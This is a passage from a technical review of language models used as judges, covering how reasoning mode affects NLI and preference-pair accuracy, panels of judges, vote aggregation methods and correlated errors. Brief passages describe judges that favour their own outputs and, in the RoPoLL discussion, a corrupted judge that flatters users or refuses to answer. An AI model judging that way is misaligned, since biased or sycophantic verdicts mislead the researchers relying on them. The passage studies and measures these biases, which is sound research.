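Thinking raised accuracy in all twelve comparisons, and by 18.8 to 21.1 points on the reasoning pairs, which cover mathematics and code. It rarely made a correct verdict wrong. The 4B model judged 16.58% of the reasoning pairs correctly only with thinking, and 1.72% correctly only without it. Qwen3-4B is one of the models that lost at least 11 points on NLI in March. If the two studies used comparable versions of it, thinking makes the model better at judging these pairs but worse at judging NLI.

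Thinking also made the 4B model's verdicts more stable. Swapping the two responses left 83.4% of verdicts unchanged without thinking and 91.3% with it. When Jayarao and colleagues had another model pad the worse response with extra words, thinking raised the share of unchanged verdicts from 73.9% to 83.5%. On a sample of pairs in 23 languages, it raised average accuracy from 75.6% to 84.5%.

The main difference between these tasks may be whether a judge can check the answer. A judge that works through a calculation can find an error in one response. But however long it reasons about the pistols item, a judge can't work out how probable a hypothesis must be before annotators call it entailment. That threshold is a convention, so the judge has to know it already or learn it from the prompt.

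The safety pairs support this explanation. What counts as a good refusal depends on a policy, and thinking helped little on these pairs. A written list of criteria helped more. Without thinking, it raised the 4B model's accuracy on safety pairs from 84.2% to 95.3% and the 1.7B model's from 71.6% to 84.5%. Seven worked examples raised the 4B model's accuracy to 91.7%. The 0.6B model did slightly worse with the criteria, perhaps because it was too weak to apply them. For NLI, a researcher could likewise explain in the prompt how annotators label borderline cases, or include a few labelled examples of them, instead of relying on the judge to work this out by reasoning.

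Xiong and colleagues found a similar contrast when they compared two OpenAI models, o4-mini (which reasons before answering) and GPT-4o (which does not). When judging answers to open-ended questions about images, the two models agreed with people almost equally often, on 69.67% and 69.57% of judgments. On answers to mathematics, science and puzzle questions, o4-mini agreed with people on 80.85% of judgments and GPT-4o on 69.79%. The models differ in more than reasoning, so this only suggests that reasoning made the difference.

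Training a model to reason can make it a less discerning judge. Xiong and colleagues tested three models that other researchers had made from Qwen2.5-VL-7B by rewarding correct answers to reasoning problems. All three had become better at such problems, but as judges they were less likely than the original to notice that one response was better on one criterion and worse on another. Training to find a single right answer may be poor preparation for weighing two defensible ones.

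How much thinking increases computation also depends on the task. Jayarao and colleagues found that it multiplied computation by only 1.3 to 2.9 in most of their tests, because the judge already had to process two long responses. The increase is proportionally larger for NLI because the prompts are short. With a 150-token prompt and a one-word answer, 1,500 tokens of reasoning multiply the text the model must process by about eleven.

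### What reasoning does to the label distribution

Chen, Hull and colleagues also compared the models' scores for the three options with the shares of annotators who chose each label. On all three datasets, the models' distributions were usually closer to the human ones after reasoning. On MNLI, the distance between the two distributions fell for six of the seven models. For Qwen3-30B it fell from 0.093 to 0.080, even though the model's accuracy dropped by 4.4 points. For the seventh model, Seed-OSS-36B, the distance rose from 0.077 to 0.083.

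These improvements are smaller than they sound. The figures appear to be squares of the Jensen–Shannon distance that Nie and colleagues used. On that scale, a uniform guess would score at least 0.091 on MNLI, and two groups of 100 people would score about 0.005 against each other. After reasoning, the seven models scored between 0.072 and 0.083, much closer to the uniform guess than to people.

This is partly because the researchers converted scores into probabilities by dividing each option's raw score by the sum of the three. Raw scores of 30, 27 and 24 then give probabilities of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, which look like near-total uncertainty. The standard conversion, softmax, uses the exponential of each score and gives 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002, which are the model's probabilities of choosing each option at temperature 1. Chen, Hull and colleagues repeated one analysis with softmax, but at a temperature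 of 10, which flattens the example to 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24. Reasoning may therefore improve the flattened scores without bringing the model's actual answer probabilities any closer to the human shares.

Their most informative experiment swapped the reasoning between models. Each of the seven models answered after reading the reasoning written by each of the seven, including its own. Across these 49 combinations, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in the results came from the reasoning text and how much came from the model reading it.

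| Result on MNLI | Due to the text | Due to the model | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Distance from human distribution | 8.7% | 83.3% | 8.1% |
| Ranking of the three labels | 13.1% | 71.1% | 15.7% |

The reasoning text determined which label came first, and the model reading it mostly determined how the remaining probability was spread. Much of the text's influence comes from its last lines. When the researchers cut each text short, the first half explained only 4.3% of the variation in accuracy, while the first nine tenths explained 65.2%. Reasoning texts usually end by naming the answer, so a second model can copy it. The 99.5% figure therefore does not show that the earlier arguments influenced the second model's answer.

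A researcher who wants a single label can take the conclusion of the model's reasoning as the verdict and, if it is wrong, look for the cause in the reasoning. Reasoning is less useful for obtaining probabilities, because it tends to end in a firm choice even when people disagree about the item. Annotators split 40, 30 and 30 on the item about Stephanopoulos and the pundits, so a confident conclusion in favor of any label would misrepresent them.

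### Why thinking might lower accuracy on MNLI

A strict reading fits most of the evidence. It explains why every model improved on abductive inference, which needs no cutoff for entailment, and how the same reasoning model could score 17 points lower with the "valid inference" prompt than with another. If Qwen3-32B lost its 254 items only by changing entailment to neutral, it changed about a third of the items with an entailment majority, which is plausible for contested pairs. The small models might still gain because reasoning helps them understand the sentences and because they had little accuracy to lose.

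Some evidence suggests that this explanation is incomplete. The chain-of-thought panel lost 2.8 points in Kohli's test, even though the original prompt did not define entailment. The word "entailment" may be enough to suggest formal logic, but if so, the definition matters less than the March comparison implies. Judges also don't seem especially strict before they reason. Of the 51 items that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong with the original prompt, the wrong answer was "contradiction" on at least 26 and "neutral" on at least 18. If strictness is the cause, it must appear mainly during the reasoning.

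SNLI is harder to explain, because it uses the same three labels and every model improved on it. Part of the improvement may come from the poor "before" scores. The mix of labels could also matter, since a drift towards neutral would raise accuracy on any dataset where neutral is the most common majority label. Comparing the models' answers label by label would show whether they drifted towards neutral.

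A model may also overthink, reaching a sensible answer early and then abandoning it. Chan and colleagues found something like this when models wrote explanations. Doubling the length of the output went with 44.3% lower odds of success, even after controlling for the model and for how many annotators had seen a contradiction. But thinking raised the success rate of all 13 models in that experiment. Models may simply reason longer on pairs they find hard, without the extra length causing them to fail. To test this, a researcher would have to compare long and short reasoning by the same model on the same pair.

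Temperature is a weak explanation for such a large loss. If randomness had switched some of Qwen3-32B's verdicts to one of the other two labels, every right verdict it switched would have become wrong, while about half of the wrong ones would have become right. To lose 15.9 points this way, the model would have had to change 28% of its verdicts, and more if the changes fell mostly on items it was already likely to get wrong. In Kohli's test, a temperature of 0.5 lowered the panel's score by only two items, although voting would have hidden some changes by single judges. The small Qwen3 models also improved at the same temperature at which the large ones got worse.

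The models may also have given one label so often that they missed most of the others. The March accuracies are low enough to allow this. Always answering neutral would score 36.5%, and always answering entailment 46.3%, so Qwen3-32B cannot have given the same label every time, but it could have favoured one. If that label were neutral, the results would look much like those of a strict reading. Changing the definition could distinguish the two, because a judge that is merely strict should return to entailment when the prompt asks only for "most likely true."

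Researchers should first rule out a simpler explanation, which is that some answers were lost. A model can reach its token limit before it answers, or answer in a form that the program cannot read. If such cases counted as errors, Qwen3-32B would have had to lose about 22% of its answers to fall from 71% to 55%. Jayarao and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B almost never failed in this way when it had room for 32,000 tokens, but the 0.6B model failed in this way on up to 13.9% of items in thinking mode.

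### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The best candidates for a test are Qwen3-8B, 14B and 32B, because they use the same weights in both modes and all lost accuracy in March. A researcher could run each model on the 1,599 MNLI items in both modes and with three prompts: one that defines entailment as a valid inference, one that defines it as most likely true, and one with no definitions. These runs would use a temperature of 0.6 and a generous token limit. Each model would judge each item five times per mode and prompt, for a total of 143,910 verdicts. Additional non-thinking runs at temperature 0 would isolate the effect of temperature.

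The main result would be how much the definition changes the effect of thinking:

*D* = [*A*(thinking, valid) − *A*(direct, valid)] − [*A*(thinking, likely) − *A*(direct, likely)]

Here *A* is accuracy, "direct" means non-thinking mode, and "valid" and "likely" are the two definitions. If strictness caused the whole loss in Qwen3-32B, the first bracket would be about −16 points, the second near 0, and *D* about −16. If the definition made no difference, *D* would be near 0. Even with one answer per item and the two modes differing in correctness on 30% of items, the standard error of *D* would be about 2 points, which is small enough to tell these outcomes apart.

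The answers themselves would help to separate the other explanations.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Strict reading | More neutral answers in thinking mode, mainly with the "valid inference" prompt |
| Overthinking | Higher accuracy when the reasoning is cut short, with every prompt |
| Temperature | A similar loss in non-thinking mode at 0.6, and frequent disagreement between repeated runs |
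| Collapse onto one label | The same label overused with every prompt, and low recall on the other two |
| Lost answers | Many runs that end without a readable label |

More than one of these explanations could be true. To test for overthinking, the researcher could use Chen, Hull and colleagues' method of stopping the reasoning at ten points and asking for an answer each time. If accuracy peaked early and then fell, the later reasoning would be making the verdicts worse. The researcher should also read the reasoning on items where a correct entailment became neutral, such as the one about Adrin's pistols, and count how often the model judged the hypothesis probable but rejected it because it was not certain.

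## Why several judges are used and how their verdicts are combined

Researchers use a panel, meaning several judges that label the same items, to outvote individual mistakes, to see how much a result depends on the choice of judge, to reduce the effect of a model's preference for its own writing, and to save money by replacing one large model with several small ones. These aims call for different designs. A majority vote can remove one judge's mistake, but it hides how much the judges differ. Researchers can see those differences by scoring with each judge separately, though this leaves the mistakes in.

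### A panel of small models against one large one

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the AI company Cohere, made panels popular. It compared OpenAI's GPT-4, then the usual judge, with a panel of three smaller models: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

On three sets of factual questions, each judge compared a model's answer with a reference answer and decided whether it was correct. The panel took the majority verdict. Human annotators judged the same answers, and the researchers measured agreement between the human and model verdicts with Cohen's kappa. On difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on chatbot responses, the judges scored each model's responses against a baseline and the panel averaged their scores. The researchers compared the resulting ranking of models with the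 public's using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Judge | Natural Questions (kappa) | TriviaQA (kappa) | HotpotQA (kappa) | Chatbot Arena (tau) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.667 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.676 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.722 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.730 |
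| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.778 |

The panel beat GPT-4 every time, but combining verdicts explains only part of its lead. On Natural Questions, the panel's kappa was 0.136 higher than GPT-4's but only 0.014 higher than that of Haiku, its best member. GPT-4's prompt also lowered its score, since adding an instruction not to overthink raised its kappa on that dataset from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel's gain on Chatbot Arena is smaller than it looks, because the scores are consistent with a ranking of only nine models, or 36 pairs. The panel put 32 of those pairs in the same order as the public did, compared with 31 for Haiku and 30 for GPT-4.

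The results of this research cover each panel member separately, although Kohli describes it as a comparison between a panel and the average judge. The panel usually did slightly better than its best member. The best member was Haiku on two tasks, Command R on one and GPT-3.5 on one, so a researcher without human labels for a new task would not know which to pick. Using a panel makes that choice unnecessary.

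At the prices of the time, the panel cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo cost $10 and $30. The panel was cheaper because its members were smaller models, and Haiku alone would have cost even less. When the members are as large as the judge they replace, a panel multiplies the cost. In the March version of their study, Chan and colleagues used nine judges for the main experiment but, to limit the expense, only Qwen3-32B for a second dataset of 8,000 pairs. With one explanation per pair from each of 18 models, there were 144,000 explanations to judge. Each needed three verdicts, so nine judges might have had to give 3.9 million verdicts.

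Verga and colleagues also found evidence for the other two reasons. The ranking of models on Natural Questions changed drastically with the judge, which a researcher using only one judge would not have seen. On Bamboogle, a set of questions that need several searches to answer, each model that also served as a judge got its most inflated score from itself. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 as a judge ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while the public had ranked it fourth.

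A panel reduces the effect of a judge's bias toward its own answers. If one of three judges overrates its own answers by 9 points and the other two are fair, the average is 3 points too high. Under a majority vote, the biased judge changes the verdict only when the other two disagree. Both results depend on the other two judges not sharing the bias, which is why the three came from different developers.

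### The Condorcet jury theorem

The argument for outvoting mistakes goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that each of *n* voters is right with the same probability *p*. Suppose also that they vote independently, so that once the correct answer is fixed, knowing that one voter got it wrong gives no information about the others. For odd *n*, the probability that the majority is right is

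*P*ₙ = Σ C(*n*, *m*) × *p*ᵐ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵐ

where the sum runs over every *m* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, and C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose which *m* voters are right. Condorcet's theorem is that if *p* is above one half (and below 1), *P*ₙ rises with every two voters added and approaches 1. If *p* is below one half, it falls towards 0.

Take nine judges that are each right 68% of the time, about the average for Kohli's panel on MNLI. The majority is right when at least five of them are:

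| Judges who are right | Probability |
|---|---|
| 5 | 19.2% |
| 6 | 27.2% |
| 7 | 24.8% |
| 8 | 13.2% |
| 9 | 3.1% |
| At least 5 | 87.5% |

Three such judges would reach 76% and five would reach 81%. But nine judges that were each right 45% of the time would together be right only 38% of the time.

Because NLI has three labels, the correct one can win with only four of nine votes when each judge's wrong answers are split equally between the other two. The panel's accuracy then rises to about 95%. When all the wrong answers on an item fall on the same label, the third label gets no votes and accuracy is 87% again.

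The assumption that *p* is the same for every item matters as much as independence between judges. If each judge is right 96% of the time on half of the items and 40% of the time on the rest, its average accuracy is still 68%. Nine judges voting independently on each item would get almost all of the easy half right but only 27% of the hard half, for a total of 63%, which is worse than a single judge. Contested NLI items may well include many on which most judges tend to pick the wrong label. Kohli's real panel scored 72.0%, far below what independent judges would have achieved.

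### Voting, averaging and weighting

In a majority vote, each judge gives a label and the label with the most votes wins, even if it has fewer than half of them. An odd number of judges cannot tie when there are two labels, but can when there are three, since three judges may each choose a different one. Kohli's nine judges tied on 11 of the 1,000 MNLI items, splitting 4–4–1 on seven and 3–3–3 on four. Li and colleagues found that odd panels still tied less often than even ones. Across four datasets, average tie rates were at most 1.3% for panels of five or seven judges, and between 2.1% and 12.3% for panels of four or eight.

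Studies handle tied votes differently. Kohli broke ties with an arbitrary but repeatable choice, as with unreadable answers. Li and colleagues left ties unresolved and gave the panel the average credit a random choice would earn, which is half if the correct label is one of two tied labels and a third if all three tie. The rule can matter when scores are close. The eleven ties in Kohli's panel could change its score by up to 1.1 points, more than its 0.2-point lead over Qwen3-32B.

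A stricter rule accepts an output only if every judge approves it. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) applies this rule to database queries written by language models, where accepting a bad query may be worse than rejecting a good one. Nine independent judges, each right 68% of the time, would all be wrong on about one item in 28,000, but they would all be right on only 3% of items. The rule is therefore better suited to filtering, where doubtful items can be rejected, than to measurement, where every item needs a verdict.

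Votes discard each judge's confidence. If three judges give entailment probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05, a vote between entailment and "not entailment" favours entailment by two to one, while the average probability is only 0.38. Averaging preserves the third judge's strong opinion, which helps if that opinion is sound but does harm if the judge is overconfident. In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky prove that a single corrupted judge, such as one that flatters the user or refuses to answer, can bias a panel's pooled score without limit, and they propose a more robust way of combining scores. A faulty judge does less damage in a vote because it has only one vote, however extreme its opinion.

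Accuracy weighting gives more accurate judges more influence. The researcher measures each judge's accuracy on items with human labels, adds up the accuracies of the judges who chose each label, and picks the label with the largest total. Kohli split the items into five parts and weighted the votes in each part by the judges' accuracies on the other four, so that no item was used to test weights it had helped set.

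Weighting the votes changes very little when the judges are similar. Kohli's judges had accuracies between 64.4% and 71.8% on MNLI. The five weakest have a combined weight of 3.30 and the four strongest 2.78, so weighting could not reverse any 5–4 vote. Nor could it reverse a 4–3–2 vote. On this panel it could only settle ties, which probably explains why it gained just two items in 1,000.

For independent judges choosing between two equally likely answers, the best weight for a judge with accuracy *p* is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) rather than *p* itself. This weight grows quickly as *p* approaches 1. Suppose a judge with 90% accuracy disagrees with two judges at 60%. Weighted by raw accuracy, the pair wins by 1.2 to 0.9. With logarithmic weights, the stronger judge wins by 2.20 to 0.81, and it would be right in 80% of such cases. With three labels, and mistakes split evenly between the two wrong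 ones, the weight becomes log(2*p* / (1 − *p*)). Kohli's judges are so close in accuracy that even these weights would not overturn a one-vote lead.

### Estimating reliability without human labels

Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates the reliability of each judge from the votes alone. It describes each judge by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the judge gives each label when each label is correct. For NLI the matrix has nine entries, so it can record that a judge is accurate on entailment but often labels neutral pairs as contradictions. The method alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the judges:

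1. Start with a rough probability for each label on each item, such as its share of the votes.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct and calculate each judge's confusion matrix from them. If *q*ᵢ(*c*) is the current probability that *c* is the correct label for item *i*, the entry for judge *k* answering *b* when the truth is *c* is *C*ₖ(*c*, *b*) = (sum of *q*ᵢ(*c*) over items where judge *k* answered *b*) / (sum of *q*ᵢ(*c*) over all items).
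3. Recalculate the label probabilities from the matrices. For each label *c*, multiply its overall frequency by *C*ₖ(*c*, *b*ᵢₖ) for every judge, where *b*ᵢₖ is the answer that judge *k* gave, and rescale the results to add up to 1.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing, then choose the most probable label for each item.

The combined verdict can differ from the majority vote. Suppose that judges A and B call a pair a contradiction and judge C calls it neutral. A and B each answer "contradiction" on 80% of true contradictions but also on 40% of neutral pairs. C answers "neutral" on 90% of neutral pairs and 10% of contradictions. If the two labels are equally common and entailment is ruled out, contradiction scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.064 and neutral scores 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144. The pair is therefore neutral with a probability of 69%, because two votes from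 judges that overuse "contradiction" are weak evidence.

The multiplication in the third step is valid only if the judges' verdicts are independent given the correct label. When most judges share a bias, the method can assign them high reliability because they agree, and low reliability to the few judges that are right. In Kohli's test on MNLI, the method scored slightly below a plain majority vote.

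Dawid and Skene's method also assumes that a judge is equally reliable on every kind of text. Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues (2025), in *SkillAggregation*, drop that assumption by adding a small language model that reads each item. They designed the method mainly for yes-or-no questions. The small model produces *s*, its estimate of the probability that the correct answer is yes. Each judge has two skill values: *p*₁, the probability that it says yes when yes is correct, and *p*₀, the probability that it says no when no is correct. The predicted probability that the judge says yes is then

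*s* × *p*₁ + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *p*₀)

Training adjusts the small model and the skill values until these predictions match the judges' actual verdicts. In one variant, the skill values also depend on the text, so a judge's verdicts could get more weight for telephone conversations than for government reports. The quantity *p*₀ + *p*₁ − 1 is zero for a judge whose answers are unrelated to the truth, including one that always says yes. A penalty keeps this quantity small unless the data support a larger value, because an overconfident judge would otherwise get too much weight.

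The final answer combines *s* with the verdicts. If *s* is 0.7, the odds of yes are 7 to 3. Suppose a judge with *p*₁ = 0.9 and *p*₀ = 0.6 returns no. This judge returns no 10% of the time when yes is correct and 60% of the time when no is correct, so its verdict divides the odds by six and lowers the probability of yes to 28%. The other judges' verdicts change the odds in the same way.

Sun and colleagues' method beat majority voting on all three of their tasks: checking dialogue for invented facts, checking answers for truth and predicting which response people prefer. Each task had only two possible answers. Sun and colleagues describe an extension to more labels, which needs a full confusion matrix for each judge, but report no results for it. On two of the tasks, the method did not reliably beat a majority vote when it had only 1,000 items to learn from, and the MNLI part of ChaosNLI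 has 1,599. The method also needs some human labels in practice, since the researchers used 250 labelled examples to choose its settings. Like the older method, it treats the judges' errors as independent once the text and the correct answer are fixed.

### Scoring with each judge separately

In March, Chan and colleagues did not combine their nine judges' verdicts at all. Each judge first labelled the original pairs of statements and then assessed explanations only for the pairs it had called contradictory. This gave each model that wrote explanations nine success rates, one per judge, and the researchers reported their mean and standard deviation. If *N*ⱼ is the set of pairs that judge *j* called contradictory, the mean is

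*S* = (1/9) × Σ (successful explanations according to *j*) / |*N*ⱼ|

They restricted the pairs because an explanation cannot reconcile two statements for a judge that found no conflict between them. If the judge had already answered "entailment", it could give the same answer after reading an irrelevant explanation, and the explanation would appear to have worked. The number of eligible judges therefore varied from pair to pair. In some published examples, seven judges were eligible, and six of them accepted one explanation while only one accepted another.

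A joint vote needs a single list of eligible pairs, and both obvious ways of making that list have problems. In the invented example below, three judges label three pairs. Each cell gives the label a judge assigns to the hypothesis before and after reading the explanation. None of the explanations contradicts its premise.

| Pair | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | contradiction → entailment | contradiction → contradiction | entailment → entailment |
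| 2 | contradiction → entailment | contradiction → entailment | contradiction → neutral |
| 3 | contradiction → contradiction | neutral → entailment | contradiction → contradiction |

If a majority decides which pairs are eligible, all three pairs are eligible. On pair 1, the explanation succeeds because A and C both answer "entailment" at the end, although it changed only A's answer. C's vote is needed for the majority, even though C never found a contradiction. The success rate is two out of three, or 67%.

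If all judges must agree that a pair is eligible, only pair 2 remains and the success rate is 100%. One dissenting judge is enough to exclude a pair, so larger panels tend to exclude more pairs. If nine judges each recognised 70% of the contradictions independently, all nine would recognise only 4% of them, or about 11 of the 275 pairs in the study. Real judges agree more often than that, but a single judge that rarely answers "contradiction" could still remove most of the data. The remaining pairs would also be the clearest contradictions, whereas Chan and colleagues chose their data for its debatable ones.

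Scored separately, judge A accepts two of its three eligible explanations, B accepts one of two, and C accepts neither of its two. The mean success rate is 39%, but the rate varies from 0% to 67% depending on the judge, partly because the judges assessed different pairs. A judge that answers "contradiction" only in extreme cases will assess explanations for harder pairs, so its success rate may be lower even if it is no stricter about the explanations.

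Separate scoring also loses the benefit that Condorcet described. Suppose that 20% of a model's explanations work and that nine independent judges each misjudge 32% of explanations, good and bad alike. Each judge will report a success rate of about 39%, because it wrongly accepts so many bad explanations, and the mean of the nine rates will also be about 39%. A majority vote on each explanation would give about 27%, much closer to the true 20%. The standard deviation of the nine rates would not reveal the problem, since all the judges overestimate by about the same amount.

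### Whether the nine judges favoured their own explanations

All nine judges had also generated explanations, so Chan and colleagues recalculated each one's average success rate without the scores it gave itself. The largest fall was 1.06 points, for Llama-3.3-70B, and the largest rise was 0.58 points, for Olmo-3-7B. The researchers concluded that the judges showed no substantive bias towards their own explanations.

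These changes are small partly because each judge contributes only a ninth of the average, so the gap between a judge's score for itself and the mean score from the other eight is nine times the change. Llama-3.3-70B accepted about 34.7% of its own explanations, while the other judges accepted an average of 25.1% of them, a gap of 9.5 points. Olmo-3-7B scored its own explanations about 5 points lower than the others did.

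Gaps of this size need not come from self-preference, because a lenient judge gives high scores to every model, including itself. If each judge is equally lenient towards every model, averaging the gaps over all nine judges cancels out the leniency. The average gap is 0.3 points, and five of the nine judges scored themselves lower than the others did. This supports the researchers' conclusion about the panel as a whole, although one judge's preference for itself could still be offset by another's harshness towards itself.

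The check would also miss a preference for related models. Four of the nine judges were Qwen3 models, and removing Qwen3-32B's scores for itself still leaves the scores it received from the other three. Two more were Tulu models, which descend from Llama. If models favour writing that resembles their own, this panel would reduce the bias less than nine unrelated judges would. To test for this, one could compare the scores that the Qwen3 judges and the other five gave to Qwen3's explanations, after adjusting for each judge's leniency.

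The October version replaced the panel with a single judge, Gemma-4-31B-it. Chan and colleagues explain that the best single judge already performed strongly, and add that a panel would still be possible in principle. Using a single judge also removes the eligibility problem, because every model's explanations are evaluated on the same 195 pairs. However, other judges can no longer outvote Gemma when it is wrong or dilute any preference it has for its own explanations. Repeating the experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol as judge gives some check on both problems.

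Gemma performed well on clear cases but was much less accurate on contested items. Other judges can therefore correct more of its mistakes there, provided they do not make the same ones.

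## How much extra judges add when their errors coincide

The nine judges in Kohli's panel came from seven developers, but together they provided about as much information as two independent judges would. They tended to be wrong on the same items, and majority voting can't correct an error that most of the judges make.

### The effective number of votes

Two judges with unrelated errors will still both be wrong on some items by chance. Error correlation measures how much more often than that they fail together. If the judges are wrong on shares *a* and *b* of the items, and both are wrong on a share *c*, the correlation is

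φ = (*c* − *ab*) / √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

The correlation between two judges' errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges fail on exactly the same items. Kohli's judges were wrong on 32.5% of the MNLI items on average, and the mean correlation over the 36 pairs of judges was 0.391. Two judges with that error rate would both be wrong on 10.6% of items if their errors were unrelated, and on 19.1% if the correlation were 0.391.

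To turn the correlation into a number of votes, score each judge 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and let σ² be the variance of that score. The average score of *n* independent judges has variance σ²/*n*, so it becomes steadier as judges join. For *k* correlated judges, each of the *k*(*k* − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of φσ², and the variance of the average is

σ² × (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) / *k*

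Setting this equal to σ²/*n* gives the number of independent judges whose average would be equally steady:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

With *k* = 9 and φ = 0.391, *n* is 9 / 4.128, or 2.18. Leslie Kish developed the formula in the 1960s for surveys, where people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers.

| Judges (φ = 0.391) | Effective votes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
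| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| 32 | 2.44 |
| No limit | 2.56 |

As the panel grows, *n* approaches 1/φ, which is about 2.6 here. Kohli concludes that no panel of current models can exceed this number, but that holds only if the added judges are as correlated with the rest as these nine are with one another. Pairwise correlations ranged from 0.161 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout to 0.603 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If every pair in a panel had a correlation of 0.161, the limit would be above six.

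Studies outside NLI report similar figures. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping data, reports a mean error correlation of 0.36 among 21 judges, making them equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Acharya and colleagues found correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 judges that rated chatbot responses, and calculated limits of 2.0 and 1.4 votes. They appear to have correlated the judges' ratings rather than their errors. Ratings also agree when every judge is right, so those limits may be too low.

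### The panel against its best member

Kohli drew 1,000 items from each of the three parts of ChaosNLI, with about a third each from items with low, medium and high annotator disagreement. The same judges also compared chatbot responses from RewardBench.

| Dataset | Mean error correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
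| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Abductive | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On SNLI, the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, got 65 more items right than the panel, which is a statistically significant lead no matter how much their errors overlap. On abductive inference, the best judge led by 25 items. That lead is significant if the panel also made at least 20 of the best judge's 88 errors, which is very likely. The panel led by two items on MNLI, which could easily be chance.

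A panel can be less accurate than its best member because every vote counts equally. When Claude is right and five weaker judges make the same mistake, the panel gives the wrong answer. On MNLI the judges were closer in accuracy, so outvoting the best member hurt the panel less, and the panel scored 4.5 points higher than the average judge.

Finding the best judge takes human labels. For a researcher who already has them from a selection test, the best single judge is the right baseline for a panel. On these datasets, adding eight more judges would have either made no measurable improvement or made the results worse. Without labels, a panel is a reasonable precaution against picking a weak judge.

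A panel also helps when the test used to choose a judge doesn't match the texts to be judged. Claude, the best judge on SNLI, scored 3.7 points lower than the panel on MNLI.

When Kohli removed each judge from the panel in turn, MNLI accuracy rose in six of the nine cases. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the largest gain, 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6). Its own accuracy was about average, but its errors largely repeated those of Claude and GPT-4o. Some of the gain is probably luck, since it is the largest of nine results.

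Majority votes often do worse than their best member in other tasks too. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, formed every possible trio from pools of 20 to 30 models on three question-answering tests. The majority beat the best member in 9.95%, 4.68% and 0.61% of trios. In every trio, at least one of the weaker models correctly answered a question that the best model got wrong, but the majority is right on such a question only if both weaker models are. Many of these trios combine one strong model with two poor ones, so the percentages understate what a careful choice of models could achieve.

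### What the split of the votes is worth

Unlike a single label, a panel's votes show how many judges agreed. Kohli reports accuracy for each level of disagreement, and readers can work out the vote splits on MNLI from those figures.

| Vote | Items | Majority verdict correct |
|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 319 | 90.9% |
| 8–1 | 178 | 78.7% |
| 7–2 | 132 | 62.9% |
| 6–3 | 144 | 64.6% |
| 5–4 | 116 | 46.6% |

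The other 111 items had votes for all three labels. Unanimous verdicts were much more reliable than the rest, but 9.1% of them were wrong. If nine judges with the same average accuracy made their errors independently, only about 0.14% of their unanimous verdicts would be wrong, even if there were only one wrong label to choose.

Some of these errors are debatable. On the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 29 times and split between the two wrong labels 22 times. On average, 35.3% of annotators had chosen the panel's answer. If annotators split 48 to 45 and all nine judges choose the label with 45, the calculation counts nine coinciding errors, though the judges may only have shared a reasonable reading. Close votes don't fully explain the overlap, because even on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the effective number of votes rose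 only to 2.67.

The table's most useful line may be the 5–4 votes, where the winning label was wrong more often than right. Replacing the panel's verdict on those 116 items with the majority label of a large group of people would correct 62 errors and raise accuracy from 72.0% to 78.2%. Relabelling 116 items chosen at random would correct about 32. A single annotator per item would not be enough, because one person often disagrees with the majority on contested items.

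Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, tested a related idea on computer code, where running a few automatic tests gives a different kind of evidence. Seven judges voted on whether each program was correct, and Shu replaced one randomly chosen judge's vote with the test result. Replacing one vote can only change a 4–3 decision. These made up 16.2% of decisions, and accuracy rose by 11.2 points on them and 1.82 points overall. Yet the effective number of votes did not measurably change. That number describes how much errors overlap across a whole dataset, so it can stay about the same when accuracy improves only on close decisions.

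### Whether judges from different developers err differently

Choosing judges from different developers, as Verga and colleagues did, seems to make little difference on NLI. In Kohli's panel, the two OpenAI models had an error correlation of 0.437 and the two Meta models 0.435, compared with an average of 0.389 for pairs from different developers. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers: Claude with Gemini, GPT-4o with Claude, and Mistral Large 3 with DeepSeek-V3.

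Two pairs are too few to measure the effect of a shared developer, but a larger NLI study also suggests the effect is small. Li and colleagues drew 2,000 random panels of nine from 32 models by ten developers, then another 2,000 with at most one model per developer. Their measure of diversity was practically the same for both kinds of panel on MNLI, and about 2% higher for the one-per-developer panels on SNLI and abductive inference.

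*SynthAVE* reports a larger difference, with error correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. However, some of its 21 judges were apparently the same model with different prompts, and these are likely to share more errors than different models from the same family would.

### How much better combining methods recover

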